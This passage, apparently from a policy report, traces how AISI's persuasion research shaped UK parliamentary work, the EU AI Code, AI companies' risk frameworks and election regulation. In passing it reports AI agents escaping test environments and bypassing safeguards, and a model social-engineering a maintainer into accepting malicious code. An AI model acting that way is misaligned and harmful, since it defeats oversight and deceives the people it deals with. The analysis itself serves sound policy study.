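The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and funds AISI, so its ministers had the most direct access to the persuasion results. Parliament has two main ways to find out how ministers used these results. Any member can put a written question to a minister, and Parliament publishes the reply. Select committees, cross-party groups that each scrutinise a department, can run inquiries, question ministers in public and make recommendations, to which the government normally responds.

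### Ministers' written answers

In May 2024, seven months before the first of the *Science* experiments, an MP asked whether the institute planned to test AI's effects on elections. The junior minister Saqib Bhatti replied that the institute would study how interacting with AI affects people, and that part of this work would "explore the impacts of frontier AI on democracy, including elections" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The first partner would be the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

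Bhatti's party lost power two months later, but AISI still carried out the research. It surveyed voters around the July 2024 election and then ran the persuasion experiments with its university partners. Bhatti had promised only research, and did not say what ministers would do with the results or how large an effect would justify a new law.

On 15 December 2025, the Labour MP John Slinger submitted a written parliamentary question citing a press release about the *Science* study, which the University of Oxford had issued four days earlier. He asked what assessment the department had made of the impact of chatbots on political campaigns in the UK, "particularly regarding regulation". Because he referred only to the press release, readers of his question could not tell that half of the study's authors had posts in that department.

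Slinger had asked about campaigns, elections and regulation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, replied in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Elections* (2025), dated 23 December. He wrote that chatbots offer both opportunities and risks, and that the government had to understand them scientifically, especially where they might affect people's mental health. He said AISI was conducting "a range of research projects", which informed the government's ability to respond, but he gave no results from them and announced no policy. He discussed none of the subjects Slinger had asked about, and Slinger had not raised mental health. The most likely explanation is that an official adapted a standard paragraph about chatbots.

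It is hard to find instrumental use in Narayan's reply. He did not announce a decision or say that the department had considered new rules and rejected them. The reply shows no visible conceptual use either. His description of AI as "uncertain and evolving quickly" would have been just as true before the experiments, and the reply reflects none of their findings on accuracy, post-training or anything else.

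Narayan's reply is closest to symbolic use, though in an unusual form. He cited no finding in support of a policy but used the existence of a research institute to show that the government was paying attention, so his reply does not count as uptake. Slinger's question counts as uptake because he took a published result to the responsible department and asked what it meant for regulation.

When Narayan replied, AISI had already published its finding that people who looked up political claims with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who used a search engine. Because that finding would have been reassuring, its omission suggests that the reply was more likely written without the research to hand than meant to hide an awkward result, though one short answer is weak evidence for either.

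Five months earlier, in July 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's assessment of a report on Russia, AI and disinformation by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Jones of Whitchurch began by confirming that the government was aware of the report. The department's own researchers received no such acknowledgement when Slinger mentioned their study. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, since the peer asked about the report itself, while Slinger mentioned the study only as background to a question about chatbots.

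### AISI's own account

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public overview of its testing, is much more informative. It covers models released up to October 2025, so it dates from around the time of Slinger's question. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems, mostly for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology.

AISI seems to have been unsure where persuasion belonged. The introduction to the third chapter lists persuasion, cyberattacks, and chemistry and biology as three domains "critical to security and innovation", but the chapter then leaves out persuasion. The sixth chapter, on societal impacts, covers it alongside emotional dependence on chatbots and the use of AI agents in finance. The executive summary also omits it from the list of capability milestones. This may only be left over from late editing. But the placement matters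 to government readers, because different officials tend to handle dangerous capabilities and social trends.

The chapter conveys some of the *Science* study's main results better than the International AI Safety Report does, and others worse:

| Finding of the *Science* study | AISI's account in the Trends Report |
|---|---|
| The average persuasive effect was 9.4 pp | No average in the text |
| Persuasion rose with model size when post-training was the same, but not reliably otherwise | Persuasion rises with size in both cases |
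| Post-training can matter more than size | Included, with the inference that future gains will more likely come from post-training |
| Small open models can rival large commercial ones | Included, with a warning that this widens access |
| Prompting for facts raised persuasion and lowered accuracy | Included |
| Personal information added 0.4 pp | Omitted |
| About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month | Omitted |

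The second row contains a mistake. AISI writes that persuasiveness increases with scale "in both cases", meaning for open-source models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way and for closed models from commercial developers. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link for the commercial models. AISI therefore overstates its own study's findings on a point that would matter to an official deciding which commercial models to monitor.

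The text and a caption are similarly inconsistent about accuracy. The text lists greater scale among the things that can make models less accurate, but the caption reports that the uniformly trained open models became more accurate as they grew. Among the commercial models, accuracy varied widely and did not simply follow size. The finding about prompts is better supported, because the researchers compared different instructions given to the same models.

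AISI considers this research alongside its reassuring study of voters and concludes that AI's growing powers of persuasion "have not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation". This inference is weaker than it sounds because the evidence on belief came from trials in which people looked things up, not from real-world use. AISI adds that other studies have reached different conclusions and calls the question open.

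The Trends Report does not name models. A caption on accuracy refers only to "Model B" and "Models A and C". AISI says it wants to show trends, not compare developers. That makes sense for confidential tests of unreleased systems, but the persuasion experiments used models that were already public, and the *Science* paper names them. A minister's adviser who relied on AISI's summary would not learn that one company's update had made the same product more persuasive and less accurate.

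AISI ends the chapter by recommending vigilance as models improve and more people use them. It proposes no law or regulation, which fits its role but leaves readers to work out what the findings imply for policy.

### The Foreign Affairs Committee

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* inquiry was an obvious place to use the persuasion research. The committee set out in January 2025 to examine disinformation campaigns by hostile states and other groups, and one of its stated aims was to understand the impact of AI. It received 55 written submissions and held seven evidence sessions.

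Two ministers wrote to the Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. In *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026), Narayan described the Online Safety Act 2023 as central to the government's response. The Act requires online platforms to act against illegal content, including foreign interference. His department's National Security Online Information Team also monitors threats in what people see and share online. In *Correspondence with the Minister for Security, Home Office* (2026), Dan Jarvis described the cross-government Defending Democracy Taskforce and work on detecting deepfakes, but withheld operational details on security grounds.

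The committee's report, *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), came out on 27 March, more than three months after the *Science* paper. Its section on the use of AI has five numbered paragraphs and cites no persuasion experiment. The committee relied mainly on submissions from academics, the Foreign Office and the Alan Turing Institute, and on testimony from Jon Roozenbeek of King's College London. These sources support the point that generative AI helps hostile groups produce, translate and spread material faster. The section's only concrete example is the use of deepfakes against female candidates in Moldova, Ukraine and Georgia.

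The committee concluded from this that AI lets malicious users create content at speed, "greatly increasing their reach and impact". Its evidence supports the claim about speed better than the claim about impact. Elsewhere in its report, the committee quotes the Foreign Office's view that much of Russia's output is of poor quality and gets little genuine interaction. The report also gives two British examples, which measure activity and exposure but not whether anyone's opinion changed. More than 1,300 accounts on X posed as young Scottish supporters of independence but appeared to operate from Iran, and people had viewed them more than 224 million times. On Reddit, the number of posts calling London dangerous or lawless rose from 874 in 2008 to 258,444 in 2024, and some of the accounts behind them appeared to be AI-generated.

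The *Science* study measured that missing step, but in nine-minute typed debates with a chatbot, which are not much like scrolling past a post from a fake account. The committee therefore could not have just multiplied 224 million views by 9.4 points. It could have used the study to separate how many people a campaign reaches from what happens to those who engage with it.

Timing may partly explain why the committee did not cite the paper. The inquiry opened six months before the preprint, and committees depend heavily on what witnesses send them. But the committee added newspaper reports from January 2026 and a parliamentary report published two weeks before its own, so it could still have added a paper in *Science*. The inquiry's focus on foreign states probably mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test covert foreign campaigns, and a clerk searching for research on Russian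 or Chinese disinformation could easily have missed their paper.

On AI, the committee recommended a "counter disinformation sandbox", a controlled setting where government departments, intelligence agencies and foreign partners could try out AI tools. It based the proposal on evidence that AI can help detect hostile campaigns. It did not name AISI as a possible host, although the institute has run large experiments on AI influence.

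### The minister's evidence in April 2026

Narayan appeared in person before the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026) inquiry on 14 April. The committee asked 91 questions, and neither the MPs nor the two witnesses mentioned the persuasion studies. AISI came up once, in Narayan's reply to a question from Emily Thornberry, the committee's chair, about AI-driven bots that amplify one another's posts. He said he was proud of the institute's access to models before their release, which he described as unique in the world.

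The MPs did bring up other research. Uma Kumaran cited work from the London School of Economics on how paid social media subscriptions had helped false claims spread before the riots that followed the Southport killings in 2024, and asked whether the department was looking at it. Narayan answered by describing how officials had worked with the platforms at the time. He had also answered Slinger's question about research by describing what part of the government was doing.

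Narayan's plans concerned other problems. A taskforce was looking at labels for AI-generated content, and the government would consult on protecting people from digital replicas of themselves. He also wanted users to have more control over the algorithms that choose what they see, and to be able to avoid anonymous accounts. Another department was mainly responsible for changes to election law, including the Representation of the People Bill.

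Narayan told the committee that the government was legislating to cover chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. His example was a person who uses a chatbot to work out where to carry out illegal foreign interference. Persuasion research has little bearing on the risk of chatbots helping offenders in this way. The new powers might one day apply to a chatbot that deceives voters, but Narayan did not give that as a reason for them.

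The law may explain why the studies were absent. Much of the session was about whether content was illegal, false or the work of a foreign state. Narayan pointed out that Parliament had chosen not to treat "legal but harmful" content in the same way as illegal content. A British campaign group's chatbot that argued openly for lower immigration or higher taxes, and got most of its facts right, might be very persuasive without breaking any of the rules under discussion. No part of this system was clearly responsible for the kind of persuasion described in the central result of the *Science* study, so a minister defending the system had little reason to bring up that result.

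The accuracy findings are more closely related to disinformation. Narayan's department is responsible for policy on false information aimed at British audiences, whether the source is foreign or domestic. That remit includes a chatbot that makes more inaccurate claims when its operator tells it to argue with facts. Talitha Rowland, the senior official who appeared with Narayan, also told the MPs that Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought the evidence for some measures against foreign interference was still incomplete. She did not suggest that AISI might supply the missing evidence.

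The Foreign Affairs Committee published the government's response to its report on 8 June. AISI's study of petitions and donations was also available by then, so officials could have drawn on evidence about political actions as well as opinions, though the timing alone does not show that they did.

### An adviser without powers

In Britain, AISI produces the evidence on AI persuasion but cannot act on it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on the companies' goodwill. They call the institute highly effective, citing the vulnerabilities it has found in new models, the organisations that have adopted its testing tools and the technical staff it has attracted into government. They do not list persuasion research among these achievements.

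The institute's dependence on companies became more awkward during 2026 as AI agents broke into real systems and more people called for regulation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path". Lack of access did not hold back the persuasion studies, because the models were already public. More legal powers would have let AISI insist on testing unreleased models for persuasion, but would not have required ministers to read the results.

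In November 2026, a second Commons committee described what such powers might include. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the UK still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. "AISI is not a regulator", the committee writes, and voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The committee identifies ten gaps, including incident reporting and the power to halt a model's release, and wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

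The committee's summary does not discuss persuasion or elections. It describes incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are more dramatic than an average shift of nine points in a survey, and they happened outside an experiment, so legislators with little time had good reasons to start with them.

Even so, the first of the ten gaps the committee identified applies well to the persuasion studies. Britain lacks definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk. AISI and its partners can report that a chatbot moved average agreement by 9.4 points, but they cannot determine whether this is too much. A threshold would have to reflect how long the effect lasts, whether the claims are true, who is paying for the chatbot and whether users know its purpose. Skilled human canvassers also change minds, and few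 people want to outlaw canvassing. The committee argues that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that researchers should inform the decision. AISI works on the same division of labour, but on persuasion the research had progressed much further than the government's decisions.

AISI says on its home page that it works with others "to shape global policymaking", and features the *Science* study there as one of three pieces of work. But it now introduces AI persuasion differently from Bhatti's answer, which was about democracy and elections. AISI's late 2026 review of two years of research opened with extremist recruitment, influence operations in many languages, and false identities that helped state-linked workers get jobs at Western companies. It also described a test that summer in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity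 challenge, used social engineering to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

These examples suit an institute that now has "security" in its name, and they could interest officials who never deal with elections. They also make the research's influence on policy harder to trace, because a finding from a study of political opinions might now inform advice on fraud or cyberattacks, where few people would look for a paper about political persuasion.

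### Private advice

Defenders of the institute could fairly object that citations are the wrong thing to count, because ministers don't need to cite a paper their own staff have explained to them.

The institute has access to the top of government. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which Downing Street published the following day. Most advice to ministers stays private, and in Jarvis's letter and Narayan's evidence, both men were especially guarded about operations against disinformation.

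But AISI's access to the prime minister is no evidence that anyone there discussed persuasion. AISI also advises on hacking, biological weapons and the loss of control over AI systems, and the appointment and the letter came nine months or more after Slinger's question. The lack of any mention in public documents should not count as a sign of private influence either, because then no evidence could ever show that a government study had been ignored.

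Private advice can visibly affect policy even when no study is cited. If the *Science* study had shaped the government's thinking, one might expect proposals on the factual accuracy of political chatbots, or concern about small open models that campaigners can train to persuade. Narayan's list in April 2026 contained neither. This is only moderate evidence that the study had no uncited influence, because the MPs had asked mainly about foreign bots and social media platforms, but it is stronger evidence than the lack of a citation. It also covers only one area of policy, and officials may have used the findings elsewhere.

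The study's influence would be hardest to detect if it led the government to do nothing. If officials read that chatbots left people as well informed as search engines did, and so advised ministers that no new rule was necessary, that would be instrumental use, but there would be no bill or consultation to cite the study. An internal briefing that gave the study as the reason would confirm such use. Without one, a minister would most naturally have explained the decision in the reply to Slinger, who had asked specifically about regulation, but Narayan gave no such explanation there.

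## EU rules, other governments and AI companies' risk frameworks

While British ministers were still describing AISI's research in general terms, the European Union had told AI developers in writing to check their models for harmful manipulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines. Independent experts and the European Commission's AI Office drafted a code of practice that explains them in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply even to companies that don't sign.

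The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It places particular emphasis on multi-turn conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

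### Which came first

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, already listed persuasion and manipulation among possible systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The *Science* study had no participants at that point.

| Date | EU Code of Practice | The *Science* study |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First draft includes persuasion and manipulation | |
| 4 December 2024 | | First experiment begins |
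| December 2024 | Second draft selects "large-scale, harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk | |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft makes harmful manipulation one of four required risks | |
| 12 May 2025 | | Last experiment ends |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |
| July 2025 | | Preprint |

The study therefore cannot have put manipulation on the list. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters wanted risks that major international documents recognised, that a developer could assess, and that had already been shown to be at least partly testable. Their examples of such documents were publications from the G7's Hiroshima Process, the UN and the OECD, and the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned that interim report, so it did contribute to the evidence behind the Code, but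 through a literature review that predates the persuasion experiments.

The final definition's reference to "multi-turn interactions" is weak evidence that the study influenced the text. The second draft's definition does not mention conversation, which Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than a written message. But earlier experiments had also used conversation, including the 2024 one on conspiracy beliefs. The final definition also mentions personalised targeting twice. That was the least effective method the study tested, so a drafter working from its results would be unlikely to stress it.

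The Code's recitals and its appendix on systemic risks refer to EU law but not to any experiments. Legal drafters seldom cite research, so without the dates this would be weak evidence that the study did not influence the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired both one of the Code's working groups and the International AI Safety Report, but the report did not cite the study until seven months after the Code was published.

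The argument in Brussels was about what legislators had agreed and what companies could reasonably test. The European Commission published the third draft of the code on 11 March (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act then complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, citing the deal they had struck. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and gave foreign interference and election manipulation as examples of the dangers. The final text partly addresses their complaint, because signatories must now consider risks to democratic processes when they look for risks beyond the four it names.

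Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts open models, made the opposite criticism of the list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the company called cyberattacks by far the most concrete of the four risks and warned that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers. The *Science* study did not yet exist, but it would have been a useful reply on concreteness because it measured both how persuasive 19 models were and how accurate their statements were. Whether a given shift in opinion amounts to "strategic distortion" is a separate question, and the accuracy scores are more relevant to it than the persuasive effect.

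### What the Code asks of a test

The studies are more useful for applying the Code than they were for drafting it. Signatories must evaluate their models for each of the four risks before release, and may draw on literature reviews and other outside research. Samwald and colleagues also require testers to work at least as hard as a plausible wrongdoer would to bring out a model's abilities, for example through extra training and careful prompts. The *Science* study gives a fair idea of what that means for persuasion. A company that only told its model to be persuasive would miss the gain from telling it to use facts and evidence.

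Such tests are slow because they need human participants. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The follow-up in the *Science* study came a month after the conversations, so a company that waited as long to see whether an effect lasted would exceed that minimum before finishing the test.

Companies and officials are still working out the details. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's taskforce of signatories spent part of its third meeting on how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation. If the government studies come to influence European practice, they will probably do so through guidance on such questions and through reports that companies send to the AI Office and outsiders may never see in full.

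Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the code by 30 July 2025, according to an update on the page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta, which makes the Llama models, refused.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion, and its partial return

Besides any legal duties, the leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical.

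OpenAI removed the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, before the last of the *Science* experiments had finished. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risk from each tracked ability to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion off its second-tier list of research categories, which covers abilities that might qualify for tracking later.

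In the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the original framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, and suggested in an interview with Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules.

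The government studies came too late to inform the decision, but their findings can be compared with OpenAI's criteria. Persuasion is clearly measurable. It is less clearly instantaneous or irremediable, and the *Science* study supports OpenAI on that point because about three-fifths of the effect was gone after a month. However, a change of mind that lasts until polling day can affect an election, with consequences that continue after the effect fades.

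OpenAI has since addressed persuasion again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, chiefly under the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers the Code's four risks, but it covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For those three, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

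The category almost certainly comes from the EU's Code, since OpenAI's definition repeats the Code's phrase about strategic distortion. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm includes the same test as the Californian law, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A nine-point average shift in opinion would not meet that test, however many people it reached. The Code also refers to the distortion of "behaviour or beliefs". OpenAI kept only behaviour, which leaves out the beliefs that the *Science* study measured, although OpenAI goes on to mention campaigns that manipulate public opinion.

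OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the same ability can serve a debating coach or a covert propaganda campaign, and only the way it is used shows which. Monitoring could also have caught the method in the *Science* study, since Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the reward model that picked the most persuasive replies.

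But the study also gives a good reason to test models before release. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate. This change didn't depend on misuse, and a trial before release could have detected it. OpenAI's preference is also somewhat at odds with the Code, in which Samwald and colleagues list model evaluations and later monitoring as separate parts of the analysis of every identified risk. The public framework only summarizes what the company gives the AI Office, so the full version may go further.

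OpenAI does not mention AISI in the Frontier Governance Framework, though it lists the US government, the European Commission and unspecified "other government agencies" among those whose feedback it may use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, already has sections on AISI's external tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI could easily cite AISI's work on persuasion too.

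Security incidents have since influenced OpenAI more than persuasion research has. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still listed the same three tracked categories as the April 2025 revision: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

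Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The study may have contributed, since its preprint had come out two months earlier. A simpler explanation is that Google had just committed to the Code, which requires companies to assess the same risk under the same name. Anthropic's framework was among those that did not cover persuasion when Mowshowitz compared them in April 2025. Anthropic also committed to the Code, and so accepted a duty to assess manipulation whatever its own thresholds cover.

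### Small models and the compute threshold

The EU Code applies only to models that the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk, usually because of the amount of computation used to train them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic calculations. Regulators like this measure because developers know the figure before a model is finished, and because it covers almost no one except a few large companies.

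Persuasion is an awkward case for it. By the estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues used, 13 of their 19 models fall below the European line. One of the 13 is Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model from the reward-model experiment:

| Model | Estimated training compute, as a multiple of the EU line | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | about 6 pp |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model | 0.07 | about 9 pp |
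| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 | 8.6 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | 10.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 46 | 9.1 pp |

The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a model trained with about a thirteenth of the compute that triggers the presumption was roughly as persuasive as one trained with almost four times the threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build persuasive systems this way, without the safeguards that large companies put on their models.

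The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, a student society at the University of Nottingham, told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence in April 2026 that the AI Act and similar rules use training compute to find dangerous systems, and that for persuasion "this fails empirically". It cited the *Science* paper as support, describing it as research published in that journal without mentioning that AISI staff had co-written it. Elsewhere in the submission, it cited AISI by name on a different subject.

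The society is right on its central point but overstates the evidence. It claims that size stops mattering once a model can complete a task coherently, but the *Science* study found a gain from size when it pooled all its models. The society seems to have confused this study with the same group's earlier paper on single messages, which is closer to the claim and is also in its reference list. The society also writes that the most dangerous models in current research fall entirely outside compute-based rules. If "dangerous" means persuasive, the top model in the *Science* study was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is well above the EU's compute threshold.

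The example has a further weakness that the society does not mention. The reward model that made the small Llama persuasive was a version of GPT-4o, so part of the system ran on a commercial model above the threshold. The one method that changed Llama itself, training it to imitate successful conversations, brought no significant gain. A small reward model might work nearly as well, and Hackenburg and colleagues think their procedure understates what such training could achieve. Until someone tests a small reward model, though, the experiment shows only that a small model can become persuasive with help from a model above the threshold.

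Defenders of the threshold can also point out that under the Act, compute creates a presumption of systemic risk but is not the only test. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to notice the model first, and a group that downloads Llama and trains it in private has no reason to disclose it.

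Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold just low enough to catch Llama 3.1 8B would also cover many ordinary models with no special ability to persuade, but it would miss the earlier Llama 3 8B, which took slightly less compute and which someone could presumably train in the same way. It would also put heavy obligations on many more developers. The Code's drafters assumed that only a few would have them, and Hugging Face already thought the burden too great for small developers. Compute may still be a reasonable first filter for hacking or weapons risks, even though it works badly for persuasion.

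Regulating by purpose is a better fit, and the AI Act does this too. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) notes that the Act separately classes certain election-related AI systems as high-risk. This classification depends on intended use, so a system built on a small model can qualify. The Nottingham submission wrongly describes compute as the Act's trigger for "high-risk systems". However, the category is narrow. It applies to systems intended to influence votes, while AISI and its partners mostly tested arguments about policy, which people make all year and often without an election in mind.

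OpenAI's two frameworks leave a similar gap. The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation but depends on legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework, which has no such thresholds, no longer covers persuasion. If OpenAI released a small but unusually persuasive model, neither framework would require the company to test its persuasiveness, and OpenAI would rely on its usage rules and on catching misuse afterwards.

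## Election regulators, election law and campaigners

Election law applies to anyone trying to win votes, whatever tools they use, so it avoids the EU's difficulty with small models. In 2026 the UK Parliament was also considering changes to election law through the Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16, make voter registration more automatic and tighten the rules on political donations. MPs first debated the bill's principles on 2 March, three months after the *Science* paper came out.

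The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, which scrutinises the department in charge of the bill, ran an inquiry alongside it. According to UK Parliament's *Modernising Elections* (2026), the committee wanted evidence on how to "reduce voters' exposure to mis- and disinformation". Although "exposure" suits false posts that people scroll past, it poorly describes the *Science* experiments, in which people spent nine minutes arguing with a chatbot that was right more often than not.

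### The submission that cited both studies

The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, a student society, reported the findings to the inquiry in April 2026, in the same document that criticised compute thresholds. It first cited a reassuringly low count of 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 general election, then argued that such material was only the most visible part of the risk. As evidence of the less visible part, it cited the *Science* and *Nature* studies, which it said showed that conversational AI shifts attitudes "across multiple countries and hundreds of issues", and does so more than traditional campaign advertising.

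That sentence combines results from two experiments. The hundreds of issues come from the *Science* study, whose participants were all British adults, and the countries come from the *Nature* study. An MP could easily have read it as a single result about voters everywhere.

The society also wrote that this kind of persuasion, unlike a deepfake, "cannot be fact-checked and labelled". (A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something that never happened.) This is too strong on fact-checking, because the *Science* team checked nearly half a million claims, mostly by machine. But the team had every transcript, while the Electoral Commission, the independent regulator of British elections and political finance, cannot see what voters type to a chatbot at home. A better fact-checking method would not give it access to those conversations.

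The society's main proposal was a permanent monitoring unit run jointly by the Electoral Commission and AISI. The unit would publish a quarterly threat assessment, including benchmarks of how persuasive AI models are, and report to Parliament before each scheduled election. It would also audit the tools platforms use to detect AI content. The society did not use the best available argument for giving AISI this role, which was AISI's part in the *Science* paper.

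A joint unit would be awkward because the Electoral Commission is independent of ministers, while AISI is part of a government department. Civil servants would be publishing assessments of political persuasion just before voters decided whether to keep their ministers in office. The committee's chair, Florence Eshalomi, had welcomed the government's withdrawal of its policy statement for the commission because she wanted the regulator to be free to act independently. A joint unit could probably be designed to protect that freedom, but the society did not say how.

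It also asked for models to be tested before release on features of their output, such as the density of factual claims. Parliament would review the rules whenever a model crossed a set threshold. The *Science* study's link between claim density and persuasion gives some support for testing that feature, but the fact-heavy prompt did worst in the later petition experiments. A benchmark based on facts per reply might therefore rank chatbots correctly by how well they change opinions but not by how well they get people to act.

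### What MPs asked and who answered

The committee heard 18 witnesses, none from AISI, in three sessions between April and June. The first two sessions dealt with AI and elections, but nobody mentioned AISI or the persuasion experiments in either. The third was about money in politics.

At the second session, on 19 May, the committee came close to discussing the *Science* study. The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Eshalomi asked whether it was possible to measure the effect of false information on elections. Marianna Spring, a BBC correspondent who investigates social media, replied that one could count how often people viewed or liked such content, and could interview voters, but that it was hard to link what people saw to how they voted. Randomised experiments are designed to measure such effects, at least on opinions and under artificial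 conditions, so the *Science* study was relevant to Eshalomi's question. The committee had put the question to Spring and to a specialist in online threats, and each answered from their own work.

Sam Stockwell, a specialist at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, said that networks linked to Russia were using AI to try to make their material more persuasive, though not always skilfully. One article aimed at British readers still contained the instructions to the chatbot, including words to the effect that Russia was good and Ukraine bad.

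Asked about the longer term, Stockwell described AI agents that would monitor social media, work out which message was likely to persuade people, and keep revising it as reactions came in. He expected this to become a concern within three to five years. The *Science* team's reward model already did a small part of this, but only within one conversation at a time, not across a campaign. Its measured effect would still have given the MPs evidence to consider alongside Stockwell's forecast.

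### Counting deepfakes

Instead, the May session relied on counts of deepfakes. Stockwell cited 16 viral cases and an early result from the Electoral Commission's pilot of a deepfake scanner. Other counts appeared during the year. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) gives new totals for the pilot. *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) covers a poll of more than 2,000 voters by the think tank Demos. Full Fact's *Written evidence* to the inquiry includes figures from the charity's fact-checking.

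| What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Viral AI disinformation in the 2024 general election | 16 cases | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
| UK voters who recalled a specific political deepfake from that campaign | about 6% | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
| Concerning posts in the 2026 pilot, as MPs heard in May | 10 in 900,000 | Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee |
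| Seriously misleading posts in the same pilot, as of October | 10 in about 3 million | Ball |
| Voters who reported seeing AI content about a candidate or politician before the May 2026 elections | 30% | Lepper |
| Full Fact's published checks with suspected AI involvement, in one month | 4 in November 2024, at least 27 in October 2025 | Full Fact |

The pilot's two results are puzzling because the number of posts more than tripled while the number of bad ones stayed at ten. The pilot continued into June, so the May figure was probably an interim count. Either the later posts contained nothing serious, or staff applied a stricter standard by the end. In the final count, the AI flagged 147 items, and human reviewers judged about one in 15 of them to be seriously misleading.

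An MP could use these figures to argue either that political deepfakes are very rare or that nearly a third of voters have seen one. Both can be true because the commission was looking for a few kinds of harmful falsehood, while Demos asked about any AI-generated material on a politician, which would include obvious jokes. People are also unsure what they have seen. Full Fact describes social media users who suspected that a real Reform UK candidate, Mark Matlock, was AI-generated because of his photograph on a leaflet.

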